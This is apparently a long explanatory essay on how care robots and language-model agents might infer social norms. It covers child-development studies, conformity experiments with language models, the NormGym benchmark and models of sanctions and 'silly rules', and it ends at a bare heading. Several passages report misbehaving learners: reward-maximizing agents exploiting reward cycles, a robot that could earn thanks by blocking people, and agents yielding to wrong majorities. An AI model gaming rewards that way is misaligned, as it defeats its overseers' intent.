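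Adults may do something similar outside the laboratory. Heyes cites a survey in 30 European countries about questionable behaviors such as paying cash to avoid taxes. People tended to find a behavior more justifiable the more common they thought it was. This is only a correlation, and people who approve of something may assume that others do it too.

Based on five studies with 629 children and adults, Tworek and Cimpian suggest one reason people go from seeing a behavior as usual to seeing it as right. People tend to explain a regularity by the nature of the things involved. For example, they think people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, which makes it easy to conclude that giving roses is good. But if roses are so attractive that people would give them even without a norm, the fact that everyone does so is weak evidence that anyone has to.

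Children make some exceptions. Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptive norms influence children’s injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, told American children aged six to nine that various behaviors were common or uncommon. Learning that a behavior was common influenced the children's beliefs more than learning that it was uncommon, except when the behavior was a matter of personal preference. In a second study, the researchers asked for the children's views before and after giving them this information, and the children did not consistently change their minds. How common a behavior is may matter less to children who already have an opinion about it. The two studies included 234 children.

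### Several people acting alike

Seeing three people each do something once is better evidence of a norm than seeing one person do it three times, because one person's repetitions may all come from habit. Preschoolers seem to notice the difference. In *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood*, they were more likely to show a social preference when several members of a group had performed an action than when one member had performed it equally often. Unexpectedly, the children preferred to learn from members who did something new.

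*Stick to the script* (Herrmann, Legare and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the number of people also changes how children interpret an action. In the study, 259 children aged three to six watched a video of one or two people using a mallet and a pegboard, and each child was scored from 0 to 6 on how closely they copied what they saw. Children who watched one person do it twice scored 2.48 on average. Those who watched two people do it one after the other scored 3.15, and those who watched two people do it once in unison scored 3.89. All three groups saw two performances, so the number of performances cannot explain the difference.

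The experimenter then asked the children whether they had done it the same way as the people in the video, and why. Some said they had done it the same way because they had to, and others said they had done it differently because they could do as they liked. Herrmann and colleagues compared 124 children who gave one of these answers. When the experimenter had introduced the video with "She always does it this way", 26 percent of those who saw one person said they had to, compared with 69 percent of those who saw two people act once in unison. When the introduction had mentioned only getting the pegs up, the figures were 14 and 39 percent.

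Two people acting in unison obviously haven't decided separately what to do, so they are weak evidence that a method works. But people rarely move in unison by accident. They are probably following a shared script, and Herrmann and colleagues had predicted the result largely for this reason. Even so, a shared script may not apply to anyone else, as when two people rehearse a dance.

Children may give more weight to what a group does than to what it approves of. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014), 44 three-year-olds watched videos in which four adults got a toy out of a device one way and a fifth adult used a much quicker way. Depending on the video, the four then praised the fifth adult, scolded the fifth adult or did not react. The children then had three devices to open, and first tried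 the majority's method on an average of 2.91 of them after the praise, 2.81 after the scolding and 2.45 after no reaction.

This shows how strongly the majority influenced the children, but not that the children ignored sanctions. Praise for a new method doesn't make the old one wrong, so children who stuck with the old one had not broken any norm. After the scolding, the majority and the sanction supported the same method.

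### Adjusting to a new neighborhood

People can also adapt to what is usual in a place without thinking it right. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment*, studied this in 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area. Each child first divided 13 quarters with an anonymous child from their own neighborhood. The children then saw a slideshow of eleven scenes from a place called Neighborhood X. In one version the actors playing the residents behaved well, and in the other the same actors behaved badly. For example, a woman either put a lost letter in the mailbox or walked past it, and a girl either waited her turn for the slide or pushed in.

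Children who saw the bad version thought that about half the residents would do things like littering. They also expected worse conduct in three situations the slides had not shown. When they divided 13 quarters with a child from their own neighborhood, they gave a median of 6. When they divided another 13 with a child from Neighborhood X, they gave a median of 5, compared with 6 among children who had seen the good version. The slides had shown nothing about this kind of sharing.

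The children's own views about which behaviors were acceptable did not change, and the slideshow had no clear effect on how much they later helped the researchers with a coding task. They seem to have learned what was usual in one place and adjusted their behavior only there. They may not have thought that anyone in Neighborhood X required them to give less. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that some children may have seen the residents as outsiders or wanted to punish them. The study also provides little evidence about whether a good neighborhood makes children more generous, because most were already giving away about half.

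A care robot that adjusted its behavior to match the majority would become less helpful in a home where the staff were unhelpful to one another. Some children resist a majority that does harm, and a robot may need to do the same.

### Whom a norm covers

Once the robot has correctly inferred a norm, it still has to work out the norm's scope. Suppose a nurse stops four people, on separate occasions, for carrying hot drinks along the corridor, and all four are staff. The rule might cover only staff or everyone. Staff make up 20 percent of the people in the home, and residents carry drinks just as often.

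If the rule covered everyone and the nurse enforced it evenly, the probability that all four would be staff would be 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. If it covered only staff, the probability would be 1. A robot that started with both rules equally likely should now give the wider rule a probability of less than 0.002. If staff made up 80 percent of the people there, the probability of all four being staff under the wider rule would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the robot should still give that rule a probability of 0.29. This applies the size principle, by which examples that fit both a narrow and a broad hypothesis favor the narrow one, more strongly with each example.

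In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people reason this way, with 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. Participants saw an island with about 100 Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. In a video, a voice said "This is against the rule" about each of four ribbon wearers, all from the same group. Participants then judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

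The table shows how often they said yes, next to the prediction of a Bayesian model that starts with the narrow and the wide rule equally likely.

| Share of islanders in the group that broke the rule | Unbiased model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 50 percent | 0.06 | 0.39 | – |
| 80 percent | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Adults extended the rule more widely when the violators came from a larger group, as the model predicts, but overall they extended it far more widely than predicted. Seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much like adults. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, regardless of the group's size. Partington and colleagues conclude that people have an inclusive bias, perhaps because they expect norms to apply broadly until they learn otherwise.

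A strong initial expectation cannot be the whole explanation. To match the adults' answer in the 20 percent case, the model would have to start with odds of about 240 to 1 in favor of the wide rule, but in the 80 percent case it would need odds of only about 2 to 1. Some adults were probably guessing, since about one in ten did not apply the rule even to another member of the same group. Adults may also have given the four examples less weight than the model did. If the model counted all four as a single observation and started with a probability of 0.6 for the wide rule, it would predict 0.23, 0.43 and 0.55, much closer to the adults' answers. Counting them this way would make sense if whoever made the video had deliberately picked four members of one group.

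The results count against the view that children automatically assume a norm applies only within a group. They do not contradict the findings of Roberts and colleagues, who described a different behavior for each group and so gave the children some evidence of separate norms. By contrast, both groups on Partington and colleagues' island dressed alike.

A care robot should also consider where its examples came from. If it works in the staff kitchen, it will see only staff being told off, even if the rule applies to everyone. It then has to decide whether the rule covers robots. Participants in the experiment faced a similar question when a spiky purple visitor arrived wearing a ribbon. In the 20 percent case, adults applied the rule to the visitor 42 percent of the time, more often than to the other islanders.

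### Majorities and conventions among language models

Language models also sometimes follow majorities. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 models on questions with one correct answer, showing them the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. When the participants had no group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3 percent of trials. This rose to 17.4 percent when the prompt described the participants as AI assistants like the model itself. When it described them as humans, the figure was 11.8 percent, which was not significantly different from the result without labels.

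Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate without labels, to 6.7 percent, and removed most effects of group membership. But these were questions of fact, on which a majority can be wrong. A norm exists partly because a group agrees on it, so some readiness to follow the group's agreement would be useful to a newcomer.

The models' response to dissent is more worrying for norm learning. In Solomon Asch's experiments, one correct dissenter reduced people's conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made no measurable difference to the models' conformity. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the dissenter did not, conformity rose to 21.4 percent. One person who does something different without being punished can be strong evidence against a norm, so a newcomer that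 disregarded such people would keep believing in many norms that don't exist.

Agreement among agents can also be shallower than it looks. According to *Silent Dissent* (2026), language-model agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally.

Groups of agents can develop regularities of their own, which researchers often study with the naming game. In the version in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), 16 agents form a network, each with three neighbors. In every round, two neighbors each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember earlier rounds but get no reward for agreement across the whole group. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports a finding by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli that populations of language-model agents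 playing a game of this kind nevertheless settle on shared conventions.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that this convergence can't be distinguished from a model's use of its training data. A model trained on descriptions of the naming game may reproduce the expected outcome. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the populations favored some conventions over others even when individual agents had no initial preference. Training on descriptions of the game would explain this pattern less readily than it would explain convergence.

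Either way, the shared letter is not yet a norm. Each agent has the same private reason to use it, which is that matching earns points. A newcomer should use it for that reason too, without assuming that the others would fault an agent for choosing differently. But they might start to, since every mismatch also takes 50 points from the partner.

### Agreement among copies of one model

Suppose ten robots in the care home all believe the armchair is off limits. If they run on the same model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so a newcomer should not count them as ten separate witnesses. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) discusses an older model by Clemen and Winkler in which the errors of different sources have correlation ρ. In the simplest case, *n* equally reliable sources are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, ten robots are worth about 1.2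 independent observers, and adding more robots can never raise that above 1.25.

The members of a group can agree because they share a bias, even if they share no evidence. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a naming game with two words, in which an agent that knows both picks the first word with a fixed probability *p*. If *p* is above one half for every agent, the group will tend to settle on the first word, and its agreement will mostly reflect the agents' design.

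*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested strongly discounted exact repetitions of evidence. It also warns that agents from one model family may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

Copies are harder to recognize when they use different words. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), language models judged news reports about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted false claims in 76 percent of cases after three identical reports and in all cases after three differently worded ones. A note saying that the copies had a single source affected its judgments, but not those of two smaller models. Different wording is weak evidence of independence among language-model agents, because one model can easily express the same judgment in ten ways.

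Telling an agent where its evidence comes from may not be enough either. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models almost always recognized which of two sources had been more reliable, but swapping the sources' track records changed the models' final choices by at most 4 percentage points.

The results of Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may even give copies too much weight. Ten of their 12 models conformed more to a wrong majority labelled as their own model family than to an unlabelled one, although the average increase was not statistically significant. Models conformed significantly less when the majority came from another family. Agents from another family are less likely to share a model's own errors, so a model should usually give their agreement more weight. People make related mistakes, known as correlation neglect. None of these experiments asked agents to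 infer a norm, so it remains unclear how much copies would mislead them in a care home.

### When to count heads

Counting how many people do something is enough when the robot only has to fit in and doing so has little downside. If people keep to the left in the corridor, the robot should too, whether people do so because of a norm or just out of habit. The count is also good evidence of a norm when people decided separately and had different reasons to act otherwise.

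An AI system should look for sanctions when a shared reason could explain the agreement without a norm, when complying would be burdensome, or when it is about to correct someone. Sanctions may also be easier for current language-model agents to use, since the *NormGym* agents learned little from watching others comply.

When the car park was next to the side door, seeing eight people use that door multiplied the odds of a norm by only 1.5. Suppose the cook then comes in at the front and the manager tells her off. The cook's choice halves the odds, because people use the front door 5 percent of the time if there is a norm and 10 percent if there isn't. But if the manager would object half the time under a norm and only 2 percent of the time without one, the objection multiplies the odds by 25. Together, the two observations multiply the odds by 12.5. The robot would have to watch about 47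 more people come in by the side door to learn as much from compliance alone.

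## Learning from sanctions

When a manager tells a cook off for coming in at the front, a care robot can treat the reproach as a penalty, which makes the front door less attractive, or as a message that staff are not allowed to use that door. Either way, the robot will usually go round to the side.

The difference matters when the robot would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose it counts a telling-off as equal to losing ten minutes, and the manager notices half of the people who come in at the front. If the robot treats the telling-off only as lost time, it will expect to lose five minutes on average, so it will use the front door whenever that saves more than five. While the manager is on holiday, it will use the front door every time it is quicker. A robot that has understood the message knows that the rule still applies during the holiday. Its designers would still have to give it a reason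 to comply. But if it has to come in at the front, for example during a fire, it at least knows that it is breaking a rule.

### Rewards and punishments as messages

Psychologists have often assumed that praise and blame work through the same learning mechanisms as any other good or bad outcome, as Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) note in *Social is special*. Teachers who assumed this would set rewards so that a learner who maximized them ended up doing the right thing. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether teachers set rewards this way.

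Their example is a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along the garden path into the house without trampling the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for every step along the path toward the house. If Fido takes each biscuit to mean "that was right", he will learn the route and end up indoors. But if he only wants as many biscuits as possible, he should keep stepping back and coming forward again to earn more. This loop is called a positive reward cycle.

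Suppose Fido gets a biscuit worth 1 for each step toward the house and nothing for a step back, and a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step he has to wait. He is standing just outside the house. Going in earns 1 and ends the game. Stepping back, coming forward and then going in earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71. Going back and forth forever earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + ..., or about 4.74, so a reward-maximizing Fido never goes in. His owner could prevent this by rewarding him only for entering the house, or by penalizing each step back by more than 0.71.

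People mostly do neither. In the first experiment, 39 people watched cartoon dogs take single steps on a grid of nine tiles and responded to each step on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. Of these people, 36 created at least one positive reward cycle. In later experiments, a single dog improved over several "game days" whatever its trainer did. People reduced their rewards as the dog improved, but still rewarded the steps along the way after seven days of perfect performance.

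In three experiments with 180 participants each, Ho and colleagues then had people train programs that really learned. Some of the programs maximized reward. The others used Bayesian inference to work out which behavior the teacher had in mind. A behavior specified one direction for each tile outside the house, so there were 2,592 possible behaviors. If teachers never made mistakes, praise for a step from a tile with three exits would rule out two thirds of them, and a scolding would rule out one third.

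People taught the whole task to the programs that treated feedback as a message. They also taught the reward-maximizing programs to stay on the path, but often failed to get those programs into the house. People did not reduce their rewards for intermediate steps any more when a program exploited those rewards than when it didn't, and the programs that were better at maximizing reward tended to learn the task less well. The results were similar when the learner was a cartoon four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

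The experiments used virtual learners and show how people teach a task, not how children understand a reproach. The meaning of a reward can also be ambiguous. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 people tended to reward a virtual dog for stepping onto any path tile, even in the wrong direction. They seem to have meant that the path was allowed, not that the step was correct. A care robot would need to distinguish a norm, such as "you may walk here", from an instruction, such as "go that way".

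A message also need not hurt to be effective. In experiments in *Punishment*, people expected a punishment that carried a message but left the offender no worse off to work as well as one that left the offender worse off. The harshness of a sanction may therefore be a poor guide to how much the rule matters. For example, a resident may only raise an eyebrow when the robot reads her letters. If the robot treated this as a tiny penalty, it would keep reading them.

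Robots that maximize approval could fall into reward cycles too. If residents thank the robot whenever it moves aside in the corridor, it could earn more thanks by repeatedly getting in their way and moving aside.

People who teach robots also do more than reward and punish. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) found that people choose between telling a robot what to do and evaluating what it has done, based on its recent performance, its overall progress and how much they have come to trust it. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) describes an experiment in which people taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting, and notes that most systems for learning from human teachers use only one method. A robot that accepted only evaluations would ignore a nurse who told it the rule, the kind of instruction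 Turing's "unemotional" channel was meant to carry.

### Predicting what the group will punish

A newcomer can also learn from reproaches aimed at other people. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built reinforcement learners that do this. The agents play simple video games in which they punish one another with a "zap". The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps. If a second follows soon enough, the target loses 10 points and leaves the game for another 25 steps.

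The method works as follows:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the game adds an entry to a record that every agent can read. The entry contains what the first agent saw and whether it zapped.
2. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates from such a view whether the group would punish.
3. Each agent learns by trial and error how to act. The classifier's verdict is one of its inputs, and it receives a small extra reward for a zap that agrees with the verdict and a penalty for one that does not.
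4. After 50 million steps the classifiers stop learning, while the agents continue to adjust their behavior.

The classifier directly influences what an agent punishes, but it affects compliance mostly through what the other agents do. Once they all punish the same behavior, any agent that behaves that way loses reward and learns to stop. The agents therefore use other agents' sanctions to learn what to punish, and lose reward when they are zapped themselves.

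In the record, every unused opportunity to zap counts as approval. This would be risky in a care home, where people let many violations pass. Suppose residents object to 30 percent of the people who walk in front of the television, and to 5 percent of everything they see people do. A classifier that estimated the chance of an objection would give walking in front of the television a score of 0.3 and, with a cutoff of 0.5, classify it as approved. Vinitsky and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the punished and unpunished cases equal total weight in training. The classifier then flags behavior that draws more objections than average, and walking in front of the television would score about 0.89.

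#### Berries and pollution

In one game, sixteen agents live among red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another color. Each color grows faster the larger its share of the berries, so everyone benefits if they all plant the same one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half prefer green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the other game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution instead of cleaning both equally.

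Both games therefore require the agents to share the work and agree on which work to do. Each agent's color shows what it last planted or cleaned, and an agent that has been eating turns gray, so anyone can spot an agent that is probably living off the others' work.

Agents with classifiers did better than ordinary reinforcement learners in both games. On average, the most common berry grew to more than half of all berries, and agents collected more reward even after Vinitsky and colleagues subtracted the harm done by zaps. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from a change in how agents used zaps.

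Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't work, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the agents then enforce that norm. A group can therefore learn its own norms accurately and still end up with a poor one.

Vinitsky and colleagues also changed parts of the method in the pollution game. When the classifiers never stopped learning, rewards rose early and then fell sharply, possibly because a successful norm leaves no new examples of punishment. Once nobody cleans the wrong pollution, nobody gets zapped for it, and the classifier may stop predicting that the group punishes it. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves still did better than the ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the public record.

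A care home has no such record, and this classifier would miss many of the home's norms because it looks at a single image. It could learn that the group objects to people carrying hot drinks in the corridor, but it could not identify someone who had pushed into the snack queue, because that person would look like anyone else in line. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that short video clips might help.

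### Fifty hidden norms

The agents in these games trained for hundreds of millions of steps. The language-model agents in *NormGym* had 200 steps to discover a norm, though they started with everything they had learned in pretraining.

Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms in four families. Access norms restrict where anyone may go, and procedure norms restrict how or when someone may act. Coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue. Allocation norms govern who may use shared seats, doors or areas.

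A newcomer spends the 200 steps in a café, running errands and trying to work out the norm. At least one of the other characters ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see someone else punished. The newcomer's final written belief about the norm is then fixed, and the newcomer runs three more errands in the café and three in a place it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. Each errand has two parts, for example ordering at the counter and then leaving. Li and colleagues arranged the errands so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

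The main measure is joint success, the percentage of these test errands in which the newcomer completes both parts without a single violation. Compliance alone would be a poor measure, because a newcomer can avoid most violations by standing still. These are the results in the café:

| Family | Example of a norm | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
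| Access (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 |
| Procedure (11) | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 |
| Coordination (16) | The queue starts one step to the right, then runs straight back from the counter | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 |
| Allocation (11) | At most two characters may be in a marked area | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 |
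| All 50 norms | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 |

The four smaller open models never scored above 3.3 percent overall. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 95.7 percent of its goals, so the errands were not its main obstacle. Its joint success fell only slightly in unfamiliar places, to 51.3 percent, so most of what it had learned was not tied to the café's layout.

No model was best at everything. Claude Opus 5 was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at queues, but worse at allocation. An overall score is therefore a weak predictor of how a model would do in a particular home, where most of the unwritten rules might be about seats.

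Li and colleagues report a score of 88.0 percent for people, based on the best performance on each norm rather than the average. They recruited 50 people, who each tried two of 25 norms, so each norm had an average of four attempts. In a simplified case where each attempt independently succeeds or fails, a 41 percent chance of success would be enough for the best of four to succeed 88 percent of the time. Li and colleagues wanted to check whether people can solve most of these problems, and the result shows that they can, but it does not show that a typical person would do better than Claude Opus 5.

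#### When a sanction is only a cost

Li and colleagues also trained a separate conventional reinforcement learner from scratch for each norm. Each trained for a million steps in the café, 5,000 times as many as a language-model agent had. Without penalties for violations or collisions, the simpler of two designs completed every errand in the café, but its joint success was only 6.7 percent. With both penalties, its joint success rose to 8.0 percent, but it completed only 10.7 percent of its goals.

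The learner chose to wait on 55 percent of its steps, and in about a fifth of the test errands it did nothing else. Each violation subtracted 20 points, as much as the two parts of an errand earned together, so the learner may have found it safest to stay put. Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions at the same time, so the collision penalty may explain some of the waiting. Still, a robot that treats sanctions only as losses to avoid could plausibly fail this way, rarely offending anyone because it rarely completes an errand.

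### Learning from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each language-model agent's stated belief matched the real norm, on a scale of 1 to 7, after every step. People who reviewed 300 of these ratings agreed with about 70 percent of them. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the agents kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned for it.

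An agent's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw someone else's violation, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. But most of the human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that nobody may move within six squares of a character from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other characters made 173 such moves, and none led to a sanction. The model kept its belief until it was penalized for one of its own moves.

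The model had ample evidence against the belief but did not use it, whereas a Bayesian learner would have given the belief up much earlier. Suppose the learner expected the community to punish only one violation in twenty, each independently of the others. The probability that all 173 violations would go unpunished is then 0.95¹⁷³, or about 0.00014. If these moves were equally likely with and without the rule, the lack of sanctions would divide the odds of the rule by about 7,000.

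The design of the test probably contributed to this. According to the paper, an agent keeps a record of the violations it has observed, but the published prompts store only the agent's own violations. They include a written notice when the agent has been sanctioned, and they keep up to five of its older violations in memory. When someone else breaks the norm, a red cross appears in the current image and then disappears, so the agent can remember the violation only by mentioning it in its written reasoning. To test how much this matters, researchers could describe everyone's sanctions in the same words and keep them in memory for the same length of time.

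#### Learning from compliance in a group chat

An earlier test without sanctions suggests that language models can learn more from others' compliance than the *NormGym* results imply. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) showed eight models transcripts of group chats whose members followed an unstated norm. For example, friends might respond to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. The model then wrote the next message, and another model judged whether it complied. Winiarek and colleagues had excluded scenarios in which a model's usual reply complied even without seeing the others' example.

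When asked only for the next message, most models complied in fewer than 37 percent of the 38 scenarios. When also told that a local pattern or norm might be relevant, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in 84.2 percent and Claude Fable 5 in 81.6 percent, but GPT-5.5 changed little and Mistral Medium 3.1 did worse.

Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore did very well here and poorly in *NormGym*. The hint cannot explain the difference, because *NormGym* also tells its newcomers that a norm may apply. But the chats are easier because all the evidence is in text that the model can reread, and the norms are habits that real groups of friends might have. The high score deserves some caution, because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, including its own, and a related Gemini model helped select the scenarios.

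Gemini's result still suggests that a model can learn a norm from compliance when it is given the relevant behavior and some indication that a norm may exist.

### Training models to learn norms

Li and colleagues tried to train this ability into Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. They trained four versions of the model. The first practiced picking the real norm from a list, the second practiced choosing a permitted action, and the third practiced judging whether someone else's move broke the norm. The fourth practiced both choosing actions and judging moves.

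The untrained model had a joint success rate of 0 percent on the new norms. The fourth version reached 13.7 percent, or 7 of 51 test errands, while none of the others exceeded 3.9 percent. Combining action with judgment seems promising, but a few errands either way would change the comparison. The version trained only to judge was also at a disadvantage because, unlike the others, it had not first learned from examples of successful behavior.

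The training worked much better on the exercises themselves. The combined version judged moves correctly 83.6 percent of the time under norms it had not practiced on, compared with 53.4 percent for the untrained model. But it usually failed to use this skill over a whole interaction. Even after training, the models barely changed their beliefs when they saw what happened to others.

A larger model might gain more from the same training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models than the ones Li and colleagues tested, but *NormGym* scores for them don't seem to be available yet, so the current scores may underestimate what the best systems can do.

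### Why a robot should not learn mainly by offending

A newcomer who violates a norm in a simulated café loses some points, but when a robot does so in a care home, much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a home has 40 local norms, the robot needs two reproaches to learn each one, and people object to half of its violations. The robot would commit about 160 violations before it learned all the norms. Ten such robots in separate homes would commit about 1,600 in total if they shared nothing they learned.

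Some violations, such as skipping the wristband check, can do harm that no later reproach can undo.

The people a robot offends most may also be the least able to object. A resident with dementia may not be able to say that the robot has moved her chair, and a sleeping resident cannot complain that it came into the room. If the robot takes silence for approval, it will learn to keep disturbing the residents who don't protest.

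Other people do object, but silently. Residents who find the robot rude may just stop asking it for things. The robot would then have fewer conversations to learn from when it needed them most.

Learning only from offenses also ignores most of the available evidence. In a home where people follow the rules, almost everything the robot sees is compliance, and the orchard simulation showed that a learner can infer many norms from compliance alone. If the robot can also learn from seeing the cook reproached, it does not have to commit the same offense to learn the norm.

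When watching isn't enough, the robot can ask. Suppose it estimates a 10 percent chance that nobody is allowed to move a resident's walking frame, and that moving it wrongly would do as much harm as losing an hour of work. The expected harm of moving it equals six minutes of lost work, so a question that takes one minute is worth asking. This calculation has to include the harm to the resident, who may need the frame to get out of bed. If the robot counted only the reproach it might receive, it would have no reason to ask while she was asleep.

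## How arbitrary rules help a group keep up enforcement

A care home's rule against moving a resident's walking frame protects her from injury, but people also enforce rules that protect nobody. If the residents always pass the biscuit tin to the left, a newcomer who passes it to the right will probably be corrected, although everyone gets a biscuit either way. Two computer models suggest why groups might keep such rules even though enforcing them takes effort. In one, the rules help members find out how many others are willing to punish violations. In the other, they give members practice at punishing.

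### Silly rules and important rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of enforced rules, important and silly. Following an important rule directly affects someone's welfare. When drivers obey a speed limit, for example, other people are less likely to get hurt. Following a silly rule has no such effect. The paper gives the example of a dress code. Breaking it may offend people, who may then punish the offender, but it does them no material harm.

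The main example comes from ethnographers' work with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They fit the length to the owner's height, use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. Smoking may make the shaft harder and straighter, but smoking the feathers seems to do nothing. The men also make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

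The Awá's treatment of one man suggests that these practices are norms rather than just habits. His arrows are 2.3 meters long, while other men's are at most 1.7 meters, and he decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialize with the rest of the village.

The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and women use them to make ornaments that men wear in religious rituals, so the Awá do not find their rules silly. An AI system that copied only the steps that make an arrow fly well would make good arrows but violate several norms.

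Even the people who follow a rule may not know whether it is silly. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash when they cook maize, and generally cannot say why, except that it is their tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. A care robot that dropped every rule nobody could explain would eventually drop one like this.

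### Finding out who will punish

Suppose a resident wants to know whether she can safely leave her handbag in the common room. That depends on whether the people there would object if someone took it. Thefts are rare, so she has few chances to find out. But people pass the biscuit tin every afternoon, and sometimes someone passes it the wrong way. If the people who object to that would also object to a theft, she can judge how safe her handbag is by seeing who objects when the tin goes the wrong way.

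Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a model. Some members of a group always punish violations they witness, and the rest never do. Everyone knows the rules, but nobody knows how many members are punishers. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every member decides whether to stay. A member who leaves receives nothing from then on.
2. The program pairs the remaining members at random and draws a rule for each pair, either silly or important.
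3. Punishers pay a small cost, *c*, to signal that they will punish.
4. One member of the pair becomes the potential victim and the other the bystander. An outsider then obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
5. If the rule is important, the victim gains *R* when the outsider obeys it and loses *R* when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

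Because the possible gain and loss are equal, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, and the share must be somewhat higher for a member who also bears *c*. Each member estimates this share as α/(α + β), where α is a running count of punishers and β is a running count of non-punishers. Every bystander adds one to α or β. A bystander adds as much information under a silly rule as under an important one, but under the silly rule the victim has nothing at stake.

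The density *d* is the probability that an interaction falls under a silly rule. In this model, silly interactions are added to the important ones rather than replacing them, so at a density of 0.9 members have ten interactions in the time they would otherwise have had one.

This requires adjusting how members value future rewards. Members multiply a reward's value by a discount factor γ for each interaction they have to wait for it. If interactions come ten times as often, each should reduce the value by much less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the factor γ<sub>d</sub> = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ).

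With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.9, the adjusted factor is 0.99. Without silly rules, current and future important interactions have a total value of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 times the value of one today. With silly rules, each interaction has only a 0.1 chance of being important, and the total is 0.1/(1 − 0.99), which is also 10. Silly rules therefore don't change the value members can expect from important interactions, so any benefit must come from better information.

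Suppose a member starts with no opinion about the share of punishers, so that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely (α and β both start at 1), and half the bystanders she meets turn out to be punishers. After two observations, her estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation, a measure of her uncertainty, of about 0.22. At a density of 0.9, she makes 20 observations in the same period, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.10. The true share could easily be 0.3 or 0.7 after two observations, but either would be rather surprising after 20.

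Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that when signaling is free, the value of perfect information shrinks to zero as the density approaches 1. This value is the advantage that a member who knows the exact share of punishers from the start has over one who must learn it. In the proof, a member stays for 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides permanently whether to leave. At a density of 0.9999, that means 100 interactions, of which on average only 0.01 are important. As the density rises further, the number of observations grows without limit while the expected number of important interactions falls toward zero, so the member can learn almost everything about the group at almost no risk.

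### False alarms and real failures

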